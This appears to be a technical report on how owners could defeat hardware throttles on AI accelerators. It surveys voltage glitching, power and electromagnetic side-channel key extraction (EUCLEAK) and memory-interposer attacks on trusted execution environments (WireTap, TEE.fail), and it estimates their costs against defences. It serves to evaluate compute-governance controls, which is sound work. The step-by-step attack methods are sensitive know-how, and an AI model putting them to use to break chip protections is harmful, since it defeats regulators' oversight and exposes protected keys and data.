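According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, each of the two faults succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed in about one in 10,000 tries. The CyberSec Guru reports that a success takes between one and 30 minutes. These figures are consistent if the equipment makes at least five or six tries a second, which is plausible because the attack ends within the first moments of start-up.

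The work took one skilled person about two years, using oscilloscopes, logic analysers and homemade circuits. Mike_hearn adds that someone first had to read the boot code from electron microscope images of the chip. To repeat the attack, an owner needs a microcontroller board that costs a few dollars, a transistor, a few wires and some soldering skill.

This attack would score about 19 points on ENISA's scale. Identification would score 6 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment. Exploitation would score 3 for up to a day's work, 2 for a proficient person and 2 for equipment. Counting the electron microscope as bespoke equipment would raise the total to 23. A console whose secrets stayed protected for 12 years would therefore rate only basic or enhanced-basic, well below the 31 points needed for the high band.

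The attack may have been easier than those 12 years suggest. A commenter in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* attributed the delay to a lack of interest, because nearly all the console's games also run on PCs. Another recalled that Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, partly so that hobbyists would have no reason to help pirates. Others replied that breaking a famous console brings prestige and that people had tried throughout. Somebody had also published a software exploit years earlier, though it reached only a less privileged part of the system. The argument about interest is probably at least half right. If so, throttles could be broken sooner, because a company with 5,000 limited accelerators has a large financial reason to start on the first day.

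Bliss works only on the 2013 Xbox One. Microsoft had switched on glitch monitors, circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, by the end of 2014. The later Xbox One S and X and the current Series consoles also divide the work between two security cores. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but has not tried it. Mike_hearn points out that Microsoft can still recognise a 2013 console over the network and treat it with suspicion. A regulator could do the same with the first production run of a throttled chip.

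### Automated search and AI tools

Gaasedelen used AI tools extensively and had them write emulators, programs that imitate the boot code and the parts around it, so he could rehearse attacks without many test consoles. The emulators helped him understand the target, while other researchers are automating the search for glitch settings.

GlitchLab, a commercial platform from the test-equipment maker Keysight, chooses a setting, fires the glitch, classifies the chip's response and uses the result to choose the next setting. Hossain and colleagues tested it on three Riscure Pinata boards, which carry an ordinary 168 MHz microcontroller. The boards ran an AES encryption, a password check and a counting loop. In each case, GlitchLab had 5,000 tries to produce a particular fault, such as acceptance of a wrong password.

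They compared two search methods. RL-Q divides the settings into regions and spends more tries where earlier ones paid off. It also homes in on the right width by halving the interval between too short and too long. SOBAS trains a statistical model to predict how the chip will respond to each setting. Both methods succeeded in all ten runs on each program, with these median results:

| Program | RL-Q, first success | SOBAS, first success | Share of SOBAS tries that worked |
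|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 25 tries, 2.7 seconds | 52 tries, 5.2 seconds | 60.2% |
| Counting loop | 50 tries, 2.2 seconds | 94 tries, 4.1 seconds | 28.4% |
| Password check | 698 tries, 34 seconds | 3,188 tries, 142 seconds | 3.4% |

RL-Q finds a first fault sooner, while SOBAS is much better at repeating one, and an attacker would want to do both. Neither of two general-purpose optimisers got past the password check within 5,000 tries. In the tests where the better of the two did succeed, the new methods were 26 to 1,237 times faster than it was. Those figures overstate GlitchLab's advantage, because the older optimisers had to search the full range of timings, while the new methods started from a range about 10 to 125 times narrower.

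The times in the table also leave out the work of narrowing the timing. In one AES run, RL-Q had to search the whole range itself and took about 600 tries, which still amounts to only minutes. To narrow the timing, the researchers also had Grok 4.6, a large language model, use measurements of the chip's power use to rank the moments most likely to produce a fault. On two sets of AES measurements, Grok's ranking led to a fault after 18 and 84 tries, compared with 129 and 205 for a simple ranking by signal strength. Grok's ranking worked on one set of password measurements but failed on another, and the simple ranking was faster on the loop.

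A Pinata is an easy target, and the researchers had access to its power supply from the start. How to make such a connection was outside the scope of their study. On the Xbox One, by contrast, Gaasedelen spent much of his two years finding a usable power line and a signal to time his glitches by. GlitchLab therefore shows that the search for settings can shrink from weeks to minutes on an undefended chip, but it provides little evidence about how long it takes to prepare a defended one.

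Two of the GlitchLab researchers, van Woudenberg and Velegalati, have gone on to AI hardware. In their training course, *Glitching Edge AI*, they use voltage glitches on the neural processors in cameras and drones to make the devices stop detecting objects while everything else keeps running. They also demonstrate how agents built on language models can automate the attack. If such tools let a merely proficient person do the identification work on a product like the Xbox One, its score would fall by 3 points, from 19 to 16, the lowest score that still earns a rating.

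### What defences do to the odds

Random delays lower *p* by making the attacker guess when to glitch. If a glitch works only within a span of 100 nanoseconds, and the chip spreads the vulnerable instruction evenly over 100 microseconds, the attacker hits the right moment once in 1,000 tries. A *p* of 1/1,000 then drops to one in a million, and the time needed rises from 17 minutes to 12 days. Random delays stop helping if the chip gives off a sign that the delay is over. Gaasedelen found faint electrical pulses early in start-up and used them to time the fault that disabled the chip's protection.

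A forced wait after each reset doesn't change *p*, but it reduces the number of tries per day. With a ten-second wait and *p* = 1/1,000, a one-fault attack would take under three hours and a two-fault attack about 116 days. Waits are therefore most useful when combined with a defence that already requires several faults.

Repeating a check should cut an attacker's success rate from *p* to *p*², which is a large improvement when *p* is small. The Pinata would gain very little, because glitches on its password check succeed 3.4% of the time. Two independent checks would take about 865 tries to defeat, or some 40 seconds at GlitchLab's speed. Identical checks may not be independent. If a glitch that defeats one check has a 50% chance of also defeating the other, the second check only doubles the number of tries. Designers vary the code and put random delays between the checks to prevent this.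 These measures cannot stop an attacker who bypasses all the checks, as Gaasedelen did by taking over the processor before it reached them.

In a lockstep design, two copies of a processor run the same program and halt if their results differ. One commenter under mike_hearn's summary says the Nintendo Switch 2 protects its security cores this way. Another suggests running the second copy a few cycles late, so that a glitch hits the two copies at different points in the program. The attacker then has to cause matching errors in both.

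Glitch detectors sense the disturbance itself. A detector that catches 99% of the glitches that would otherwise succeed cuts *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to a hundredth of its value. If the chip merely resets after an alarm, the attacker waits 28 hours instead of 17 minutes. Detectors can also miss a glitch on a supply line they do not monitor. Researchers extracted secrets from the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller with built-in detectors, by glitching it.

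A detector is far more effective if alarms have lasting consequences. Suppose the detector catches 99% of tries, and the chip burns a fuse at each alarm and shuts down permanently after ten. The attacker gets about ten tries per chip, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and so opens about one chip in 10,000. Finding the right glitch settings would destroy many more chips, since even GlitchLab needed dozens to thousands of tries on an easy target. An attacker would look for a way to cut the power before the fuse burns, or practise on a related product without the lockout.

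Lockouts are risky for the manufacturer, because an ordinary disturbance in a data centre's power supply could trigger one and destroy expensive chips. Even simple detectors take time to get right. According to commenters in crtasm's thread, the 2013 consoles contained anti-glitch circuits that Microsoft left switched off because it had not finished debugging them.

### A throttle that checks once and a throttle that keeps checking

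One successful fault per boot defeats Design A, which checks its signed firmware only at start-up. If getting that fault takes half an hour and the machine then runs for three months, the owner loses about 0.02% of the machine's time. Adding more checks to the boot code makes the attack take longer, but even a two-fault attack like Bliss takes only minutes once somebody has found the settings.

The owner of a large fleet would probably automate the attack. TechSpot reports speculation that developers will turn Bliss into a modchip, a small board that stays in the console and repeats the glitch at every start. At $5 to $10 each, the parts for 10,000 boards would cost about as much as two or three accelerators, though the soldering would cost more. A data-centre GPU should be harder to glitch than a console, because it draws hundreds of amperes and the capacitors around it resist sudden changes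 in voltage. The added difficulty depends largely on whether its security processor has a separate power supply that an attacker can reach.

Checking continually makes a glitching attack much less likely to succeed, as long as the attacker has to defeat every check. Design B compares a meter with an allowance while the chip runs. If it checks once a minute, the attacker would need a 99.95% success rate on each of the day's 1,440 checks to have an even chance of getting through the day. GlitchLab's best rate, on an undefended chip, was 60%.

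An attacker would instead use one fault to make a lasting change, such as skipping the code that starts the meter or corrupting the stored allowance into a huge number. Bliss similarly used two faults in the first moments of start-up to gain control until the power went off. A meter that runs in firmware is as vulnerable as Design A, so continual checks need fixed circuits that no firmware can switch off and an allowance stored so that corruption can be detected.

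Design C has such circuits in thousands of security blocks, but an attacker might be able to open the blocks a few at a time. Suppose each glitch makes each closed block accept a false authorization with probability 1/1,000, and a block that has accepted one stays open. At one glitch a second, 99% of the blocks would be open after about 77 minutes. A detector that cut the power at each glitch would prevent this, because losing power resets every allowance to zero. Shorter allowances would also help. If each lasted five minutes, the attacker could keep only about a quarter of the blocks open at any time, but honest owners would also need a new authorization every five minutes.

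## Reading keys from power use and radio emission

An attacker using a side channel lets the chip run normally, measures the power it draws or the radio waves it emits, and works out its key from the measurements. Unlike glitching, this doesn't make the chip malfunction, and glitch detectors and lockouts don't stop it because the attacker does nothing that would trigger them.

### Why power use depends on data

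A digital chip represents each 0 or 1 as a low or high voltage on a wire, and changing the voltage takes a little energy from the power supply. If eight wires all carry 0, eight change when the processor puts the byte 11111111 on them, but only one changes for 00000001. The current the chip draws at that moment therefore depends on the byte. Changing currents also create a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up.

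A recording of the current or the field during one operation is called a trace. A single trace can reveal the secret. Suppose a chip checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The trace shows where it stopped, so the attacker can find each character in turn. There are 2.8 trillion eight-character passwords made of lower-case letters and digits, but this attack needs at most 288 tries. Reading a secret directly from a trace is called simple power analysis. Brkić notes in *Power Analysis Attacks 101* that it is also a basis for glitching, as in Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One.

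Simple power analysis fails if the chip goes through the same steps whatever the secret is, as it does when running well-written AES code. In 1999 Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published differential power analysis, which gets around this by using many traces to reveal differences too small to see in one.

### Finding one byte of an AES key

The shortest AES keys are 16 bytes long, and nobody can try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. But at the start of an encryption, the chip handles each byte separately. It XORs each input byte with one key byte, which flips the input's bits wherever the key has a 1, and looks up the result in the S-box, a fixed public table. An attacker who knows the input byte lacks only the key byte, which has 256 possible values.

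In differential power analysis, the attacker guesses the key byte and uses the guess to predict one bit of the S-box's output for every trace. The attacker puts traces with a predicted 1 in one group and the rest in another, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is right, the groups differ in that bit, and a small difference in power remains after averaging removes most of the noise. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, so the two averages nearly cancel.

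Eric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier improved on this in 2004 with correlation power analysis, which predicts a whole byte at a time:

1. The attacker records many traces with different, known inputs.
2. They guess the key byte, compute the S-box output that the guess implies for each input, and count the 1s in it. This count, called the Hamming weight, is the predicted power use.
3. They calculate how strongly the predictions correlate with the measured power at each moment in the traces.
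4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other 255 guesses and keep the guess with the highest correlation.

The predictions for two guesses and four inputs look like this:

| Input byte | Predicted 1s if the key byte is 0 | Predicted 1s if the key byte is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 82 | 0 | 6 |
| 83 | 6 | 0 |

If the chip draws a lot of power for inputs 12 and 83 and little for 9 and 82, the key byte could be 0 but is unlikely to be 1. The same traces work for all 16 bytes, so the attacker has 4,096 guesses to test. A computer can test them very quickly, so most of the effort goes into the measurements.

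### How many traces an attack needs

Even a wrong guess shows some correlation by chance. With *N* traces, these chance correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*N*. Let ρ be the correlation for the right guess. With 256 guesses and thousands of moments in each trace, the attacker makes around a million comparisons, so ρ should exceed the scatter by a factor of about five to rule out a fluke. That means ρ ≥ 5/√*N*, or

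*N* ≥ 25/ρ²

The attacker needs about 2,500 traces if ρ is 0.1 and 250,000 if it is 0.01. At 1,000 encryptions a second, recording takes 2.5 seconds in the first case and about four minutes in the second.

The length of the attack grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so a defence that reduces the correlation to a tenth makes the attack 100 times longer. For example, IBM surrounded the electronics of its 4758 bank processor with solid aluminium and filtered the power supply. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the shield sits inside the tamper-sensing membrane so that an attacker cannot cut a slot in it to act as an antenna. Random delays also lower the correlation, because the attacker can no longer be sure that the same moment in two traces shows the same operation.

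Laboratories often test for leaks without trying to recover a key. They record one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then look for moments when the averages differ by more than chance explains. Waszkiewicz (2026), in *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, ran this test on AES in a programmable chip, using ChipWhisperer equipment and 20,000 traces for each configuration. The differences exceeded the usual threshold at 84 points in the power traces and at 10 in the electromagnetic ones. Failing this test shows that the data affects the signal, but an attacker still has to find a model that can recover the key from the leak.

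### Masking

Masking hides a secret value by splitting it into random shares. The chip picks a fresh random number *m* for every encryption and works separately on two shares, *m* and the secret XORed with *m*. Each share alone is random, so its power use doesn't depend on the secret. An attacker has to combine the power readings for both shares from the same trace, for example by multiplying them.

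For a single secret bit whose shares each correlate with the power readings at ρ, the product correlates at only ρ². The number of traces needed rises from 25/ρ² to 25/ρ⁴. With *d* shares it is 25/ρ²ᵈ, so each further share multiplies the work by 1/ρ². The recording times below again assume 1,000 traces a second:

| Shares | Traces if ρ = 0.1 | Traces if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 2,500 (2.5 seconds) | 250,000 (4 minutes) |
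| 2 | 250,000 (4 minutes) | 2.5 billion (29 days) |
| 3 | 25 million (7 hours) | 25 trillion (about 800 years) |
| 4 | 2.5 billion (29 days) | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (8 million years) |

Masking works well only on a chip that is already noisy. If ρ is 0.5, each extra share only quadruples the attacker's work. The chip must also keep the shares apart. If the two shares of a byte pass along the same wires one after the other, the wires change wherever the shares differ. The number of wires that change is the Hamming weight of the secret byte, so the attacker can ignore the masking. Programmers can easily make mistakes like this, which are hard to see in the code.

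### From Google Titan to EUCLEAK

The best-known recent attacks on certified chips target signatures rather than AES. In 2021 the French security company NinjaLab broke Google's Titan Security Key, a small device used to sign in to websites. The device proves its owner's identity by signing a challenge with a private key that never leaves it. In *A Side Journey to Titan*, Lomne and Roche (2021) recovered such a key from the radio emissions of the device's NXP secure element.

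The attack required about 10 hours with the device, then another six hours of computing. Beforehand, the attackers worked out how NXP's code behaved on a similar smartcard that they could program themselves.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, used the same approach on a more widespread product, the YubiKey 5, whose secure element comes from Infineon. Both devices sign with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret random number *k*, called the nonce, and computes

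*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is a fingerprint of the message and *N* is now a fixed public number. The signature consists of *s* and *r*, which the chip derives from *k*. Rearranging the equation gives

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*

Everything on the right except the nonce, *k*, is public, so anyone who learns the nonce of one signature can calculate the private key. Knowing a few bits of the nonce from each of several signatures is also enough, with some further mathematics.

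Infineon's code was vulnerable when it computed *k*⁻¹. It used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainders, and the time each division took depended on the numbers in it. The code first masked the nonce by multiplying it by a random number. Roche reconstructed the masked nonce from the division times, then had to remove the mask. Because the mask was only 32 bits long, it had about 4.3 billion possible values, and a standard search algorithm found the right one in seconds.

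The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer and an oscilloscope. Roche recorded the YubiKey with a better oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The coil picked up the signal through the chip's package, so he only had to remove the YubiKey's plastic case. Recording the Titan had needed much more care. Recording 200 signatures took about five minutes. Six of the recordings suited his method, and he recovered the key from five of them, an average of one success per 40 signatures. The analysis took about 24 hours, mostly to match patterns by hand, and Roche expects that automation would cut this to less than an hour.

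Someone cloning a stranger's YubiKey would also have to steal it, close the case again and return it unnoticed. Roche estimates that all of this would take under an hour if the case opens and closes easily. The owner of a throttled chip would not have to steal it or repair it.

Finding the attack took far longer, about two years with long pauses. Roche could not choose or read the keys in a YubiKey, so he practised on a cheap programmable smartcard from Feitian with a similar Infineon chip. The card could also check signatures, an operation that Infineon had left without some of its protections, presumably because it handles no secrets. This made the algorithm much easier to reconstruct.

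Between 2010 and 2024, Infineon's chips and the vulnerable code passed about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. The attack would score about 19 to 23 points on ENISA's scale, depending on how an evaluator rated the equipment, well short of the high band. Roche found that one laboratory, TÜViT, had carried out all of the evaluations. The certificates are therefore much weaker evidence of security than 80 independent attempts to break the chip would be, because evaluators who have already accepted a piece of code may not look at it afresh.

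### What followed EUCLEAK

Infineon fixed its code by making the mask as long as the nonce, but most devices already in use cannot receive the fix. Yubico had been replacing Infineon's code with its own, and YubiKeys shipped with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from this attack. Older ones stay vulnerable because fuses on the chip block firmware updates. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that Yubico turned down individual customers who asked for replacements, saying the risk was low. A regulator would face a similar choice about whether to replace chips if a throttle's flaw lay in code that nobody could change, except that the attackers would already have the chips.

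Roche demonstrated the full attack only on the YubiKey and the Feitian card. He saw the same leak in a newer Infineon chip and similar patterns in an Infineon TPM. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied that these were vulnerable. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German information security office BSI later recertified three Infineon TPM products with updated software and was still analysing others. It also said that the German identity card was not affected. A later certificate (BSI, 2026) covers two Infineon TPM models at the level meant to stop attackers of moderate potential.

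*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat EUCLEAK in two weeks. The team could not get a commercial probe in time, so they wound a half-millimetre loop from thin cable and built an amplifier for it. They recorded the revealing part of the signature, but ran out of time to improve the signal and extract a key. Published research had cut the time needed to identify the attack from two years to something like weeks for a skilled team. The analysis was still a substantial job, though Roche's finished software would have reduced it.

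### Raspberry Pi's AES challenge

Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap computers and microcontrollers, has tested a masked version of AES in public. Its RP2350 microcontroller keeps its firmware on a separate flash chip, where anyone can read it. Customers can encrypt the firmware to keep it secret, and the RP2350 then decrypts it at start-up with an AES key stored in one-time-programmable memory. The decryption software splits the key into four shares and processes data in a random order.

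In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 to the first person or team to extract enough of the encryption key to make decrypting the firmware on its RP2350 chip practical. Under the rules in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2025), entrants could use power, radio emission, timing or any other side channel, and the finished attack had to work on a locked chip. The company later clarified that fault injection was out of scope. It also ruled out reading the key memory with light or an electron microscope, and weakening the AES code. To help entrants practice, it supplied a program that let them set their own keys and that signaled the start of each encryption.

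Nobody won in the planned three months, so the company moved the deadline to the end of 2025. Around January 2026, still without a winner, Raspberry Pi made the challenge easier by removing the random ordering and the timing variations, which left the four shares as the main defence. The difference could be large. If an operation can happen at any of 16 moments, the correlation at each one falls to about a sixteenth, and the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. (Adding the readings from all 16 moments together brings the factor down to about 16.)

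The company extended the deadline again, to 30 April and then to 31 October 2026. No winner appears to have emerged. The company's own tests had found a correlation that could be used to distinguish an all-zero key from an all-one key, but none that narrowed down an ordinary key much.

The result is encouraging for masking, especially as entrants could practise with known keys. But a $20,000 prize would not pay for two years of work like Roche's, and a commenter on the company's announcement called it far too low to attract people with the right skills. The challenge is therefore better evidence about hobbyists than about a firm with millions of dollars at stake. An attacker could also bypass the AES code. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026) described how researchers read a secret from the same chip's one-time-programmable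 memory with a laser and about $250,000 of equipment.

### When a throttle has a secret to leak

Side channels matter to a throttle only if its chip handles a secret, and checking a signature doesn't require one. The RP2350, for example, checks firmware signatures against hashes of public keys, which are no use to a thief, but it needs a secret AES key to decrypt the firmware.

| What the chip does | Secret it holds | What someone who extracts the secret can do |
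|---|---|---|
| Checks signatures on firmware or licences | None | – |
| Decrypts its firmware | Decryption key | Read the firmware and look for bugs, but not sign a new version |
| Checks licences with a shared key | The key that also makes licences | Make licences for every chip with the same key |
| Signs attestations | The chip's private key | Forge statements from that chip |

Designs A and B can therefore avoid side-channel attacks on the throttle itself if they only check signatures, and so can the versions of design C that store no secret keys. A designer might prefer a shared key because the circuits are smaller and faster, which matters when a chip has 10,000 security blocks. But a shared key would give attackers a secret to look for, and if every block held the same key, they could measure it at any of the 10,000 blocks.

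Attestation is harder to do without, because the regulator needs evidence that only the chip could have produced. If the same code checks licences and signs attestations, the owner can study it while it checks licences, as Roche did on the Feitian card. Both operations are therefore worth protecting equally, even though checking a licence uses no secret. The protection should extend to any memory the signing code uses, since some kinds of memory encryption let an interposer recognise repeated values.

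Limiting how often the chip uses a key would stop some attacks. At one operation a day, collecting 250,000 traces would take 685 years. But the 40 signatures EUCLEAK needed on average would take 40 days, and one good recording can be enough. The owner also controls the server and can usually request as many attestations as they like unless the chip enforces a limit.

None of these results come from an AI accelerator. The thousands of arithmetic units on such a chip create far more electrical noise than a smartcard does, and a heatsink normally covers the package. If the extra noise cut the correlation to a tenth of its value, a correlation attack would need 100 times as many traces. The noise would offer less protection if the attacker measured during start-up, while most of the chip is idle, and placed a coil directly over the security processor. It would also be a weaker defence against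 an attack like EUCLEAK, because timing differences can be read from a less precise signal.

Separate keys add more to the cost because, as Roche points out, the attacker has to repeat the recording for every secret. At an hour per chip, forging attestations for 10,000 accelerators would take ten benches about six weeks of round-the-clock work. A firm could afford that, and it might not need all 10,000 keys. A single stolen key would be enough if the regulator did not notice several machines reporting under one identity.

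## Reading and redirecting memory traffic to break trusted execution environments

The owner of a server can also steal an attestation key by watching the wires between the processor and its memory modules. Current server TEEs encrypt this traffic, but the encryption reveals when a value repeats. In 2025 researchers used these repeats to recover keys from fully updated machines, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

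### Why repeated data shows through the encryption

Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's server processors encrypt data in the memory controllers, so data in the caches is unencrypted. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so the same value produces different ciphertext (encrypted data) at different addresses. But writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption, and Intel's server TEEs use it too.

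Suppose a program stores one secret bit at a fixed address and rewrites it every second. The letters and digits here stand for ciphertexts:

| Second | Secret bit | Deterministic encryption | Fresh encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | K7 | K7 |
| 2 | 1 | QF | QF |
| 3 | 1 | QF | 3B |
| 4 | 0 | K7 | ZD |
| 5 | 1 | QF | M2 |

With deterministic encryption, someone reading the memory bus without the key can see that the bit changed after seconds 1, 3 and 4. The sequence must therefore be 01101 or 10010, and anyone who knows that the program starts with 0 can tell which one it is. With fresh encryption, every write looks new, so all 32 sequences remain possible.

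Programmers usually protect secrets from side channels with constant-time code, which runs the same steps whatever the secret is. *Obelix* (2025) points out that such code is particularly vulnerable to someone watching ciphertexts. The code may write to an address even when the value there stays the same, and after each write the observer can tell from the ciphertext whether the value changed.

The original version of SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, used fresh encryption, which was stronger than what Intel used later. But it ran on PCs and protected no more than 256 MB of memory, according to Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. Servers need to protect a terabyte or more.

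Fresh encryption requires a number that changes with every write to a memory block, and the processor needs that number again to decrypt the block. The chip has far too little space to hold the numbers for every block. If the processor stores them in ordinary memory, an attacker can carry out a replay attack by saving a block with its number and checksum, then putting all three back later. *SecDDR* (2022) describes the standard defence, a tree in which each level protects the level below and only the root stays on the chip. To check one block, the processor may have to fetch an entry from every level, which takes time and memory bandwidth.

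*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) gives Intel's reasons for dropping the tree from its servers. Each added level multiplies the protected memory by eight. Going from 256 MB to a terabyte, a factor of 4,096 or 8⁴, would therefore take four more levels. Keeping the same number of levels would instead take 4,096 times as much storage on the chip. Without the tree, the only slowdown is a small delay for encryption.

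In a paper first published in March 2021, Intel acknowledged that the server version no longer detects altered or replayed memory if the attacker uses hardware. It keeps data confidential from someone who sees the ciphertext once, but not from someone who watches it change. The 2025 attacks exploited these weaknesses.

### From false memory sizes to interposers

An earlier paper, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), used an interposer to record which memory addresses an SGX program visited, since the pattern alone can reveal what the program is doing. It named two likely attackers: insiders at a cloud company, and end users attacking their own machines to get at licences and other protected data. The owner of a throttled chip is much like those end users. But the equipment for such attacks reportedly cost around $170,000, which reassured operators of TEE services.

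BadRAM, published in 2024, needed only $10 of equipment. As SecurityWeek explains, a small chip on every memory module stores the module's size, and the attacker makes it report a false one. If the reported size is twice the real size, the processor uses addresses that don't exist, and two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The processor protects the TEE's address but not the second address, called an alias. An attacker can use the alias to copy encrypted data out and write it back later.

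Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including checks for aliases at start-up. The same research team got around them in 2025 with Battering RAM, an interposer for DDR4, the older of the two memory generations now common in servers. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the team is based, puts the cost of the device at under €50. It passes addresses through unchanged while the machine starts, then begins redirecting some of them, so a check that runs only at start-up does not detect the redirection.

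WireTap, published at about the same time by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that only reads DDR4 traffic, without redirecting it. The researchers match the ciphertexts to known values, as in the toy example. They extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They suggested a faster memory bus as one remedy, but within weeks they had read traffic on DDR5, the faster generation, with an attack they named TEE.fail.

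| Attack | Equipment | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | Access to the size chip on a memory module | Breaks AMD SEV-SNP; start-up checks now detect it |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | An interposer on DDR4 memory and control of the host's software | Reads and replays protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on DDR4 memory and control of the operating system | Extracts an SGX attestation key |
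| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from programs protected by SEV-SNP |

The attacker must control the operating system, which is difficult for a burglar or a dishonest technician but not for the machine's owner, who installed it.

### How TEE.fail recovers an attestation key

The TEE.fail team built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with an outdated, second-hand logic analyser that was not designed for DDR5. The conference poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes what they had to do next.

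Intel's TEEs start only in a server with at least eight memory modules, which together have 16 channels, and the interposer could monitor just one. The researchers worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules, then altered the operating system so that the data they wanted landed on the monitored channel. They also had to keep emptying the caches, because cached data doesn't cross the memory bus. They controlled how the program in the TEE advanced, so they knew which step each recording belonged to.

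They targeted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations. The processor signs with ECDSA, the algorithm that Roche attacked in the YubiKey. Anyone who learns the secret nonce of one ECDSA signature can calculate the private key. To save time, the signing code prepares a table of intermediate results, splits the nonce into small pieces and uses each piece to pick an entry from the table. If the pieces are four bits long, for example, the table has 16 entries and the code picks from it 64 times for a 256-bit nonce.

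The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts of the table's entries. They matched the traffic during signing against this dictionary to find which entry the code had picked each time, which gave them the nonce. They needed only one signature to recover the key. With it, they could sign a statement that any computer, including one with no TEE, was a genuine and fully updated Intel machine.

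AMD keeps its attestation key out of main memory, so this method does not expose it. TEE.fail instead extracted signing keys from a program running under SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which makes the memory controller refuse the hypervisor's requests to read a customer's encrypted memory. The feature does not stop an interposer, which sits between the memory controller and the memory.

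TEE.fail would score roughly 15 to 19 points on ENISA's scale. Identification would add 5 or 6 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment. Exploitation would add up to 3 for time, 2 for a proficient attacker and 2 for equipment. A server processor vulnerable to this attack would therefore get either no rating or a basic one.

### How unprotected GPU work passed attestation

A customer who rents a GPU for confidential work checks two statements, one from the processor that the customer's virtual machine is running inside a TEE, and one from the GPU that it is genuine and has its protection switched on.

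Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to forge the processor's attestation report. They didn't need to forge the GPU's, because NVIDIA's reports did not identify the virtual machine the GPU was serving, so a genuine report from a GPU in another computer worked too. Both reports passed the customer's checks while the work ran with no protection. The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for confidential computing. One was a front end for a large language model, whose users would have believed that nobody else could read their conversations.

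The attack exploited a weakness in how the two statements fitted together, without a leaked NVIDIA key or an attack on the GPU itself. This weakness matters to a regulator who wants proof that a chip is still throttled. If the regulator accepts any valid report, an owner can submit reports from one compliant GPU in place of reports from unthrottled ones. The regulator needs a list of the chips each site should have and a separate report from every chip on it.

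A list of this kind also limits the use of a stolen processor key, because Intel's certificate ties the key to one processor's identity. An owner would need to steal more keys, which is tedious but affordable. At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers. At WireTap's pace of 45 minutes per key, taking one key from each server would occupy a single bench for 39 days, plus the time to fit the interposers.

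### Replies and remedies

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were out of scope, and AMD said the same of Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel told Goodin that full protection against attacks on memory would significantly raise the total cost of ownership. AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can hinder reading memory from a machine that is switched off, but it doesn't claim that SEV-SNP stops interposing on a running one. NVIDIA pointed to physical controls around the servers.

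Goodin makes a fair complaint about marketing. He says that the makers do not state these limits prominently, and that more than a dozen organisations have promised more than the hardware provides. He quotes NVIDIA as promising protection from "anyone with physical access to the servers."

The direct remedy is to bring back fresh encryption with integrity and replay protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption circuit through a microcode update, so existing processors will stay vulnerable. Software can help by storing a counter next to each piece of sensitive data so that no block repeats. The TEE.fail team suggested a 64-bit counter for every 64 bits of data, which doubles the space required. That is acceptable for a few keys but not for a whole virtual machine. The counters alone also would not stop an attacker from putting an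 old block back.

Other proposals leave the weakness in place and try to verify that the machine is somewhere safe. Secret Network, a blockchain service, had relied on attestation to admit any computer whose TEE looked genuine. These computers all shared one master key, so an attacker who compromised one could decrypt the whole network's data. After the WireTap attack, the service admitted only computers on a curated list.

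*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a general version of such a list. Every major server TEE reveals a chip ID, a number unique to the processor, in data that the manufacturer has signed. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its chip ID. A customer checks the ordinary attestation and compares its chip ID with the one in the certificate. An attacker with a stolen attestation key still cannot pass off a machine in a basement as one in a guarded data centre, because the key belongs to a processor with a different ID. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors only, and AMD has one for cloud companies.

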